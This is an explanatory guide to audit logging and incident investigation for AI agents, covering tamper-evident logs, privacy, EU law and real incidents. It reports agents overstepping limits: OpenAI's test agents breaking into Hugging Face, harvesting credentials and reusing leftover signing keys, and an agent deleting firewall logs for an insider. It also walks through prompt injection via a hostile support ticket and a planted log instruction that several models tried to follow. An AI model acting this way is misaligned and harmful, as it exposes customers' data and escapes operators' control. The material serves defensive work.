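| Attribute | Contents | Status in the convention |
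|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` for a tool call | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Name of the tool | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Identifier of the call | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Description of the tool that ran | Recommended if available |
| `error.type` | Type of error | Required if the call failed |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Arguments | Opt-in |
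| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Result | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Conversation the model received | Opt-in, on the model's span |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Definitions of all available tools | Opt-in, on the model's span |

These are the names used before the conventions moved to their own repository, which Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June. The names may still change. In August, TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, described the conventions as still in development and advised developers to track versions. For MCP calls, a separate attribute, `mcp.method.name`, gives the type of request, such as `tools/call`.

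With its default settings, standard tracing records the name of the tool, the time and any error, but not the recipient or text of an email. OpenTelemetry's convention for tool calls also has no attribute for the user, the permission check or a person's approval. The Kubernetes proposal adds its own `allow` and `deny` values because OpenTelemetry doesn't define any for such decisions.

A poisoned tool's description can also be missing from a trace recorded with the default settings. A span for running a tool includes that tool's description, but the malicious tool in the WhatsApp demonstration never ran. Its description would appear only in `gen_ai.tool.definitions`, which the convention recommends leaving off by default because it can be large.

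OpenTelemetry has good reasons for leaving out content. Prompts and results can contain personal data, take up a lot of space and fall under privacy rules. The convention describes three approaches:

1. By default, the software records no instructions, inputs or outputs.
2. The software records them directly on the spans. This suits test systems, or production systems whose storage meets the relevant privacy rules.
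3. The software puts them in a separate store and records a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes.

The shop's full record uses the separate store. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet documented a common format for the references, so the shop has to choose one and make sure its investigators can follow it.

### Diagnostic messages, telemetry and audit logs

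An audit log has to account for every action it covers. Diagnostic messages help developers find faults, and telemetry helps operators monitor speed, cost and errors, but both remain useful even if some records are lost. A system can therefore produce large amounts of both and still have no audit log.

| | Diagnostic messages | Sampled telemetry | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | Developer | Operator | Investigator or auditor |
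| Events | Whatever the developer chose to write | A share of tasks | Every action of the listed kinds, including refusals |
| Form | Mostly free text | Timings, counts and standard attributes | Fixed fields that answer known questions |
| When a write fails | The program continues | The program continues | The company decides in advance whether the action may proceed |

Sampling is the most important difference. Companies often keep only some traces to save money. Suppose an attacker sends the shop 200 hostile tickets and each exposes 10 order records. If the shop keeps 10% of its traces, it will have records of about 20 of those tickets and can identify about 200 of the 2,000 exposed orders. That may be enough to show that something is wrong, but the shop couldn't tell the other customers that it had leaked their data.

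Some systems wait until a task ends, then keep every trace that contains an error or a long delay and only a few of the rest. This works well for finding faults, but a successful theft may be quick and produce no errors, so the system is likely to discard its trace.

The Kubernetes examples write the audit entry as a span in the trace. If a company used that design and applied ordinary sampling to whole traces, it would lose audit entries whenever it dropped a trace. Audit entries need a route that sampling doesn't affect. OpenTelemetry similarly recommends that content kept in a separate store should be uploaded even if the system drops the span. But without an audit record, an investigator might have the text of an email and no record of who sent it.

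If the host writes an entry only after a call finishes, a crash before then can leave a sent email with no record. The host can avoid this by recording the intended action before the call and adding the result afterwards. If an entry has no result, the investigator knows to check with the mail provider whether the email was sent.

If the audit log is unavailable, the shop has to either stop the agent or work without a record. It could let the agent keep reading tickets and drafting replies, but hold emails and refunds until the log works again. Customers would wait longer for answers during the outage, and an attacker might cause one deliberately.

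The shop can keep its telemetry and use the same trace identifier there and in the audit log. An operator who notices an unusually expensive task can then find its audit record without access to every customer's messages. The audit log needs separate storage in any case, because the shop has to protect it from alteration and may have to keep it much longer than the telemetry.

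## Keeping logs intact, private and available

An audit log is of little use if the agent it describes can change it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches on a company's devices and has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even when the person asking isn't allowed to.

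The request contained no hidden text or clever wording, so an injection filter would have had little to detect. The agencies instead recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding every request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

### Separate, append-only storage

Ordinary software, usually in the host or gateway, writes the log entries. But an agent with a file or shell tool that runs under the same account as the host can edit the host's log file like any other file. The log should therefore be kept on a system for which the agent has no credentials. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that keeps its policy, keys and audit log on such a system.

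The host needs permission only to add log entries, not to change or delete them. Append-only storage enforces this, and some cloud services can also lock each file until a set date.

This protects the log from the agent, but outsiders still have to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if it runs within the operator's own systems. If a customer sued the shop over leaked data, the shop's evidence would come from storage it controls.

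### What a hash chain detects

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. For each record, the logging software computes

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || means joining two pieces of data. The first record uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and all the records before it.

Suppose someone changes the recipient of an email in the third record of a five-record log. A checker recomputes *h*₃ and finds that it differs from the stored value. The attacker could replace the stored *h*₃ too, but then *h*₄ would no longer match, because the software computed it from the old *h*₃. Deleting the third record or swapping it with the fourth would also break the chain.

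However, an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash from the third record onwards, since the calculation requires no secret. Removing the latest entries is even easier. If the attacker deletes records 4 and 5 with their hashes, the first three still form a valid chain, which doesn't show that any records are missing.

Operators can detect both attacks if they also store the newest hash, *h*₅, where the attacker can't change it. A log that ends at *h*₃, or has a different *h*₅, doesn't match that copy. Kodathala's gateway provides its newest hash on request so that operators can store it elsewhere.

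Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain in *Agent Flight Recorder* by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000, including the last two. The chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing both changes to the final event. The attacker in this test can't have recomputed the later hashes, because a fully recomputed chain would have passed at every position. The 90% detection rate therefore applies only to tampering that leaves those hashes unchanged.

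An attacker can still remove entries undetected if they were recorded after the last outside copy of the hash. If the shop copies the newest hash every minute, up to a minute of entries is at risk. For refunds and other irreversible actions, the host could record the intended action and copy the hash before making the call. The shop can use the hash to detect missing entries but not to restore them, so it also needs a second copy of the records.

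Bindschaedler and colleagues consider that a hash chain with write-once storage is sufficient for internal audits. Companies that expect disputes with one another can agree on a shared public log or on a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time. A public blockchain is useful mainly when they haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. Based on the researchers' estimates, a system that logs a million events a day and publishes one hash per 100 events would cost about $23 a day on a low-cost network and about $68,850 a day on Ethereum's main network.

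Publishing a log's hashes externally can also expose a dishonest operator who keeps two versions of the log and shows each to a different auditor. A chain can't reveal this because both versions would be internally consistent. In the researchers' test, only a comparison with the published hashes exposed the second version.

The full system added about 48 microseconds to a typical event, while the model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so speed is not a good reason to leave out integrity checks.

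### Proving one record among a million

To check an early record in a hash chain, an auditor needs every later record up to a hash they trust. That could mean handing over a million records, many of them about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records individually, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. With four records, the calculation is:

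```text
a1 = H(record 1)    a2 = H(record 2)
a3 = H(record 3)    a4 = H(record 4)

A = H(a1 || a2)     B = H(a3 || a4)

root = H(A || B)
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the shop gives the auditor that record, `a4` and `A`. The auditor computes `a3` from the record, then `B`, then the root, and compares the result with a root stored earlier outside the shop's control. If the two match, the record was in the log when someone stored that root, and it hasn't changed since.

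The proof needed two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes are enough for a million records. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in this way. It also uses consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of the log contains the older version unchanged.

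### False and missing records

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree shows that a record was true or complete when the software wrote it. If a compromised host logs the wrong recipient for an email, the chain preserves the false entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their system's goals. They also warn that nobody can trust new entries once an attacker fully controls the machine that writes them.

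Records can also be missing without any tampering. Kodathala tested two agent programs that could use a gateway but still had their own shell, file and web tools. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools instead of the gateway, so the gateway had nothing to log. Companies can prevent this by turning off duplicate tools and blocking every network route except the one through the gateway. They can also keep passwords in the gateway so that other tools can't use them.

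The shop can look for gaps by comparing its log with records from systems the agent doesn't control. If the mail provider delivered 312 messages and the log contains 311, one email bypassed the logging or its entry has disappeared. The comparison works only if the records are independent, so the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to change the provider's history.

### Secrets and personal data in the log

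A log with exact arguments and results needs as much protection as the customer database itself. The shop can combine four methods:

| Method | What an investigator can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Read everything except the removed parts | The removed parts are gone for good, and filters miss some sensitive data |
| Separate encrypted storage | Read the full content with the right key | A stolen key exposes the content, and a lost key destroys the evidence |
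| Access control | Read the full content with permission | It doesn't protect a copy that leaves the system |
| Keyed hashes | Find records that share a value | Nobody can recover an unknown value directly from its hash |

Redaction works best for passwords and access tokens, because an investigator rarely needs their values. The logging software should remove them before it computes the record's hash, since changing the record later would break the hash chain. Redaction is less suitable for the text of an email, which may be the only evidence of what leaked.

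Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that keeps the full content of each event available in separate storage, encrypted with its own key. A hash chain covers small records that contain only basic details and a hash of that content. If an auditor needs three events out of a thousand, the operator can release just those three keys. But the software derives the keys from a shared key for each batch of events, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

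Access control should cover the log as well as the original data. The shop could give investigators access to the full content for a limited time and record each time they open it.

Append-only logs also make it harder to erase a customer's data, because deleting a record breaks the chain. Kodathala's gateway solves this by clearing only the encrypted content of the record. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover the gateway's decision and a hash of the content, but not the encrypted text. Another method is to destroy the encryption key, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that destroying one event's key isn't enough if the batch key can recreate it. They leave open whether such erasure satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because that depends partly on whether the remaining details still identify a person.

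### Why a plain hash doesn't hide a phone number

A digest that remains after erasure can reveal the data if the original was short. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. There are 10¹⁰ possible ten-digit numbers. A computer that tries 10 million a second would need

10¹⁰ / 10⁷ = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes, to try them all. The shop's customer numbers have only four digits, so checking all 10,000 would take about a millisecond. A long email is usually impossible to guess, but one written from a template may have only an order number missing.

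Adding a random value to each phone number before hashing doesn't help much if the log also contains that value. The attacker would have to repeat the search for each record, but each search would still take only 17 minutes.

A keyed hash, such as HMAC, combines the number with a secret key *k*:

t = HMAC(k, phone number)

An attacker can't test guesses without the key, so the shop should store the key separately from the log and keep it from the agent. The same phone number always produces the same *t*, so an investigator can find every call that involved one customer without seeing the number.

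The same property lets anyone who can read the log link a customer's records, even without knowing who the customer is. Changing the key each month would limit this, but investigators would then need the old keys to follow a customer across months. Keyed hashes are a good way to search a log, but the shop should still treat them as personal data.

### Volume and what to keep in full

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day and each complete record takes 20 KB. The log grows by

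1,000,000 × 20 KB = 20 GB a day

and reaches 3.6 TB after 180 days, before any backups or search indexes. Integrity data adds little to this. Records in the full version of *Agent Flight Recorder* averaged 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log, a difference of about 43 GB over the same period.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make agents' logs big and often repetitive, and they recommend storage-efficient logging. For example, if the tool definitions are 50 KB, including them in each of a million daily records would add 50 GB a day. The host can instead store each version of the definitions once and put its hash in the records that refer to it.

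The company can also decide which calls need complete records:

- For emails, payments, deletions and changes to permissions, it should keep the full arguments and results, because these actions can cause lasting harm.
- It should also keep refused calls and human approvals in full.
- It should keep a copy of any text from outsiders, such as support tickets and web pages, in case it contained an injection.
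- For routine reads from its own databases, identifiers and version numbers may be enough if the company can recover the old versions.

If 10% of calls need the full 20 KB and the rest need 1 KB, the log grows by 2.9 GB a day and reaches 522 GB after 180 days, about a seventh of the original size. However, the shorter entries may omit details of a routine read that later turns out to matter. In the hostile ticket case, the order lookups were ordinary reads, but the shop would need to know which customers' records they returned.

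The shop can keep different parts of the log for different periods. It might delete full message texts after 90 days but keep the shorter records for a year. It also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as someone suspects an incident, because an investigation may start only days before the evidence is due to be deleted.

A large log also has to be easy to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the record of one safety check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on a named field returned only the correct record. The researchers wrote both the scenario and the queries, so the results of a real investigation would probably be less clear. But the result supports using fixed fields instead of free text.

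### Hostile text that an AI assistant reads later

A complete log includes the text of any attacks. If the shop stores the hostile ticket in full and later asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's log, the assistant will read the same injection. The assistant may also have access to more customers' data than the support agent had.

Kodathala tested this by placing one instruction to leak data in the middle of an otherwise harmless log. Five models read versions of the log ranging from about 500 to 48,000 tokens.

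| Model | 500 tokens | 4,000 | 16,000 | 48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Refused | Attempted | Refused | Refused |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Refused | Attempted | Attempted | Attempted |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Attempted | Attempted | Attempted | Attempted |
| Qwen3 235B | Attempted | Attempted | Attempted | Attempted |

The models attempted the leak in 12 of the 20 combinations. DeepSeek's results suggest that a model may follow an instruction in a long log that it would refuse in a short one, but Gemini's results don't fit that pattern. The test shows that the risk is real, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how common it is, because it used only one instruction and no leading models from late 2026.

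Kodathala's gateway blocked all 12 attempts because it checked the caller's permissions and ignored the surrounding text. The shop can also rely on permissions by giving its log assistant read-only access and no way to send messages or open web addresses. The assistant could work from fields such as the tool, time and number of records returned, and leave the stored messages to a human investigator.

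These restrictions wouldn't stop an injection from changing the summary. An attacker could hide text that instructs the assistant to describe a suspicious task as normal. The shop should therefore use fixed rules for its most important alerts and treat the assistant's summary as a guide to the log rather than evidence.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains specific duties to keep logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to two dates:

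- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk because of their role in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

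| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Providers, who must build the system this way |
| 19 | Keep automatically generated logs for at least six months | Providers, for logs under their control |
| 26(6) | Keep automatically generated logs for at least six months | Deployers, for logs under their control |

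Article 12, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires logging that can help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after its release. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, it doesn't require a record of each tool call's exact arguments. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it also doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

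The logs must last for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A company that deletes logs after 180 days would fall slightly short, because six calendar months contain at least 181 days. The Act's ten-year rule covers technical documentation, not logs. Article 21, in the Council of the European Union's text of the Act as adopted, lets an authority make a reasoned request for access to the logs that a provider controls.

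The European Commission's *Article 26* also limits the deployer's duty to logs "under their control", so a company that rents an agent from a vendor may meet that duty while the vendor holds the most useful records. A company that needs those records for its own investigations should secure access to them by contract. Banks and other financial institutions with record-keeping duties under EU financial services law must keep the AI logs as part of the records they keep under that law.

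For most high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date, the Act will apply to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Developers change agents often, so many companies may not be able to rely on this exemption for long. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some products in Annex I where other EU safety law gives equal or better protection. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. This power doesn't extend to the deployer's duty in Article 26.

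The shop's support agent probably isn't high-risk, because it answers questions about parcels. That could change if the shop used it to decide which customers may buy on credit. Whatever its status under the AI Act, EU data protection law applies to the personal data in its logs, so the shop needs a reason to keep that data and a date for deleting it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

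## What logs showed, and failed to show, after real incidents

A company can keep complete logs for six months and still not notice an attack recorded in them. The company also needs software that checks new entries as they arrive and someone who responds to the alerts. In incidents that companies and researchers have described publicly, alerts revealed only some of the problems, while others were found by accident or by an outside security firm.

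### From records to alerts

Many companies collect security records in a security information and event management (SIEM) system. Hosts, gateways and servers send it their log entries, and it converts them to common fields such as time, user and tool. It then checks new entries against a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. A person or another program decides whether the alert is serious and, if so, contacts whoever is on duty.

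The NSA recommends sending MCP records to an existing SIEM partly so that developers can tell security staff which patterns are suspicious. Security staff can recognize signs of a stolen password in a log but may not know which tools a support agent should use.

The shop could start with five rules:

| The system raises an alert if | Records it needs | Would it catch the hostile ticket? |
|---|---|---|
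| An agent calls a tool outside its approved list | Agent and tool | No, the agent used its normal tools |
| One agent has five refused calls in ten minutes | Refusals and their reasons | No, the policy allowed every call |
| A tool definition differs from the approved version | Hash of each definition the model received | No, the definitions hadn't changed |
| The mail provider's history doesn't match the audit log | Both sets of records | No, the email appears in both |
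| An agent reads one customer's order and then emails a different customer | Owners of the records read, and the recipient | Yes |

The four rules that miss the ticket still help against poisoned tools, repeated attempts and servers that secretly send extra messages. But the rule that catches the ticket depends on knowledge of the shop's business, so a SIEM vendor is unlikely to supply it.

An alert can also trigger an action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend alerts that can pause an agent, and procedures that automatically restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. In the shop's example, the request to send the email was completed in nine seconds, so an alert could help stop a later leak but not that one.

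### Why baselines of normal use are noisy

Rules catch only activity that someone anticipated. The SIEM also raises an alert when an agent departs from its baseline, a statistical description of its usual activity, such as how many calls it makes per task.

This works best for software that does the same thing every time. Agents don't, even when two prompts look identical. The six agencies give three reasons: the model's output is partly random, the rest of its context may differ, and the data it reads may have changed. In the NSA's example, one travel assistant might connect a request to an earlier email about holiday plans, while another treats the same request as new. An attacker can exploit this by planting material in the context beforehand.

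Suppose the shop's agent makes an average of four tool calls per ticket, with a standard deviation of two. If the shop sets the alert at three standard deviations above the average, any ticket that takes more than ten calls will trigger it. A ticket from a customer asking about five parcels could easily do so. The hostile ticket took three calls, fewer than average, so it would not trigger the alert.

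Extra baselines add false alarms, just as extra filters do. If the shop tracks 20 measures, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks independently of the others, about 18% of those tasks will raise at least one false alarm, or about 55 of the 300 tickets in a day.

The shop can reduce the noise by choosing measures that vary little in legitimate work. The number of calls varies a lot between tickets, but the agent nearly always reads only one customer's orders per ticket, so reading three customers' orders would stand out. The shop should also start a new baseline whenever it changes the model or the system prompt, because either change can alter what is normal.

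Even monitoring against a good baseline can miss an attacker who has stolen an agent's credentials. The agencies note that detection models are usually tuned to recognise normal behaviour, so they may not flag activity under a trusted identity until something clearly abnormal happens.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) called it the first significant autonomous AI hack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a data-processing machine. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

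Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own alerts. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records, and says the connection between several signals revealed the break-in. It later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, so its response to the attack may have been slower than it wanted.

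The attackers' action log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from it, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. It has an interest in promoting open-weight models, but a company that planned to use a hosted model could well have its requests blocked too.

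Hugging Face couldn't tell from the log who was responsible. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it had reported the attack to the police but didn't know which model had powered the agents. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had been trying to complete cybersecurity tests.

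According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, on 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realising its own part in it. On 19 July, OpenAI linked an attack on one of its internal systems to its cybersecurity tests and began revoking credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The stolen credentials connected two sets of records that had no trace identifier in common.

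Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test the same day, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

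Hugging Face closed the routes that the agents had used to run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's changes include tighter limits on network access for tests, alerts to staff within 30 minutes and an automatic pause if a problem remains unresolved. Such an alert would come far too late to stop a single email, but it could have helped here, because the agents took up to 13 hours to gain administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, according to Willison's timeline.

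In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that its production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That suggests the main failure was where the monitoring ran. However, a test on activity already known to be harmful doesn't show how many false alarms the safeguards would raise during ordinary research.

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing left the environment. Hugging Face was suitably cautious in its first disclosure, reporting access to some internal datasets and saying it was still checking whether customers' data had been affected.

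### Microsoft 365 Copilot's missing file names, 2025

An alert can't work if the log field it checks is empty. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording which file it had read. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that this happened whenever a user asked for a summary without a link to the file. Korman discovered the problem by accident while testing a product that relied on the audit log.

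Copilot still created a log entry, but without the file's details, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. An investigator could see that an employee had used Copilot but not whether they had read a confidential contract, for example. Whether the details were missing seems to have depended on how Copilot presented its answer. The software that opens the file should log the access, because a user's instructions to the model can't change that record.

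Nobody has published a count of the incomplete entries. Korman argues that the fault could easily occur by chance, so any company that used Copilot before the fix may have gaps in its log. He learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the problem to Microsoft a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. A company that didn't read the news could therefore still be treating its old logs as complete.

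Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test a few days later in which the author asked Copilot for a summary without a link and found that the audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. A separate compliance record in the user's mailbox now seemed to include them too.

Companies can compare the two records, but both describe Copilot's activity and come from Microsoft's service, so they may not be fully independent. Analysing the audit log in a SIEM, as Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* recommends, wouldn't have helped either, because the SIEM would have received the same empty fields.

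### Asana's MCP server, 2025

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. UpGuard (2025), which quotes the company's email to customers, doesn't explain how Asana found the bug. Asana said there had been no hack. It put the number of affected customers at roughly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

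This kind of fault is hard to spot in a log of calls because a real user makes a permitted request and the server returns a result without an error. Software can detect the fault only if the log also records which organisation owns the returned data, so that it can compare that organisation with the caller's.

Asana could tell from its records which organisations' staff had used the server, and it notified those organisations on 16 June, 12 days after it found the bug. Customers could ask for logs about their own users and a list of those users whose data others might have read. They depended on Asana for this evidence because their own records would show what their staff had requested but not what outsiders had received.

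UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. But Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed and delete anything that wasn't theirs, which suggests that it couldn't tell from its own logs whether this had happened. A customer that found such data would have been wise to note what it was before deleting it, since the data might have been the only proof of a leak.

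Asana fixed the code and kept the server offline for nearly two weeks. SOCRadar's *Real-World MCP Server Vulnerabilities* reports that Asana also reset every connection. Customers had to reconnect manually, so each could decide whether to use the server again.

### The malicious postmark-mcp package, 2025

The unofficial Postmark server that secretly copied emails to an attacker was postmark-mcp, a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The security company Koi reports that the first 15 versions were harmless. Version 1.0.16 introduced one line of code that added a hidden recipient to every message. Koi's scanner flagged the change in the package's behaviour.

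A user's AI application couldn't have detected the theft from its own records, because the server's code added the extra recipient after the call left the host. An alert on changed tool definitions would probably have missed it too, because Koi says nothing else in the version changed. An alert on a new package version would have given the company a reason to inspect the code.

The emails did leave evidence. Koi and Postmark, which had no connection with the package, both told users to search their email logs. A company that kept its mail provider's full delivery history could find every message with the hidden recipient and work out which passwords or customer records they contained.

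Nobody knows how many emails the attacker received. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending the attacker a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but called this a guess. It assumed that the package was downloaded 1,500 times a week and that a fifth of those downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation. Paubox reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, and one organisation may download a package many times.

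The dates are also uncertain. Koi describes a tool that developers had come to trust in their daily work. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later, which would have left little time to build that trust. The OSV vulnerability database published a public warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September.

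The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies remained on users' machines. Each company had to find and uninstall its own, then replace any credentials that had been sent by email. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of installed MCP tools and their versions, which would have made the search much faster.

### Demonstrations that resemble the hostile ticket

The closest published match to the shop's hostile ticket is a researchers' demonstration. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes a test against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes support-desk software. An outsider submitted a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee used an AI tool to process the ticket, the tool followed those instructions with the employee's access. It could then copy internal data into the attacker's ticket.

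Lists of incidents often mix such tests with real harm. The Coalition for Secure AI includes both the Asana exposure and the Supabase demonstration in its examples of "significant security incidents". Demonstrations are good evidence that an attack can work, but weak evidence of whether a company would notice it. The researchers already know what happened, when, and which text caused it, while the shop's investigator starts with only a customer's complaint.

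### Investigating the hostile ticket

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups: the system itself, its context, and mistakes in how the agent understood its task. It recommends collecting activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools to tell these causes apart. Much of this is too sensitive to publish, so the people who run the agent have to collect it.

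Customer C-2217 has told the shop that a stranger knows their address and recent order. As soon as the complaint looks credible, the shop should pause the `send_email` tool and log deletion. The agent can keep drafting replies for staff to send by hand.

**Find the outgoing email.** The investigator searches for emails that the agent sent to someone else after reading this customer's order. If the shop has loaded its audit records into a database, the search might look like this:

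```sql
SELECT trace_id, recipient, provider_message_id
FROM email_actions
WHERE 'C-2217' = ANY (owners_read)
  AND recipient_customer <> 'C-2217';
```

The result is the email to C-1042. The investigator then opens the stored text and compares it with the mail provider's copy, which would also show any recipient the mail server added. If the log didn't record whose orders the agent had read, somebody would have to read every email sent since the order. Without the stored text or the provider's copy, the shop might never establish that the agent was the source.

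The investigator can use the email's trace identifier to find the other records from the task, including the copy of ticket 5512 that the model received. That copy contains the hidden request and appears before the order search. Without the identifier, the investigator would have to match records by time, which is unreliable if the agent handles several tickets at once. If the shop hadn't stored the copy, it would have to rely on the current version of the ticket, which the attacker may have edited.

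**List the exposed records.** The agent read the orders of two other customers, C-2217 and C-3380. Suppose the email contains only the first. The number of people the shop may have to warn depends on which records survive:

| Surviving evidence | Other customers possibly exposed |
|---|---|
| The email text and the results of the order search | 1, plus 1 whose order the agent read but didn't email |
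| The results of the order search only | 2 |
| Only the fact that the agent searched the orders | Up to 10,000, because its permissions covered everyone |

The investigator should also check the task's other calls before deciding that C-3380's order stayed inside the system. A remote server could have passed on data it received, and the shop's own log wouldn't show that.

An investigator can search for the hash of the ticket's text to find every task in which the agent read an exact copy, including tasks where a colleague reopened the ticket or asked for a summary of the day's messages. Because the attacker may have sent reworded versions, the investigator should also search by sender and for any task in which the agent read several customers' orders. Refused calls may reveal earlier attempts that failed.

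If the agent keeps notes between tasks, it could also have saved the ticket's hidden instruction and read it again later. OpenAI's tests showed a similar danger when one model used a key left by earlier agents. If the shop doesn't log what its agents write to memory, it could block the attacker and still have the instruction in its system.

The email's audit record shows that an administrator gave the agent permission to read all orders until the end of January. The shop should withdraw that permission, close the attacker's account and replace any password or token that appeared in the leaked messages. It can then check the log to confirm that the old credentials no longer work.

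If the shop didn't record who granted each permission, it might remove one grant and overlook another that gives the same access. If several agents shared a key, replacing it would interrupt all of them. A company that can't tell which credentials an attacker obtained has to replace far more of them. Hugging Face began replacing its secrets more widely as a precaution.

The best fix is to limit `query_orders` to the customer who opened the ticket. The shop can test this without a model by sending the order server a request for another customer's order under ticket 5512. The server should refuse it every time, and the refusal should appear in the audit log. The shop should also give the agent the stored ticket in a test system with invented customers, and check that the log and alerts work. The Copilot fix needed the same kind of check, because the audit record could be incomplete even when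 the answer on the screen was correct.

A fix that relies on the model, such as a new warning in its system prompt, needs many more tests. If the attack still worked 0.5% of the time, the shop would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Without the stored ticket, the shop would have to test with an imitation, which the model might handle differently.

### Why replaying the prompt may not reproduce the email

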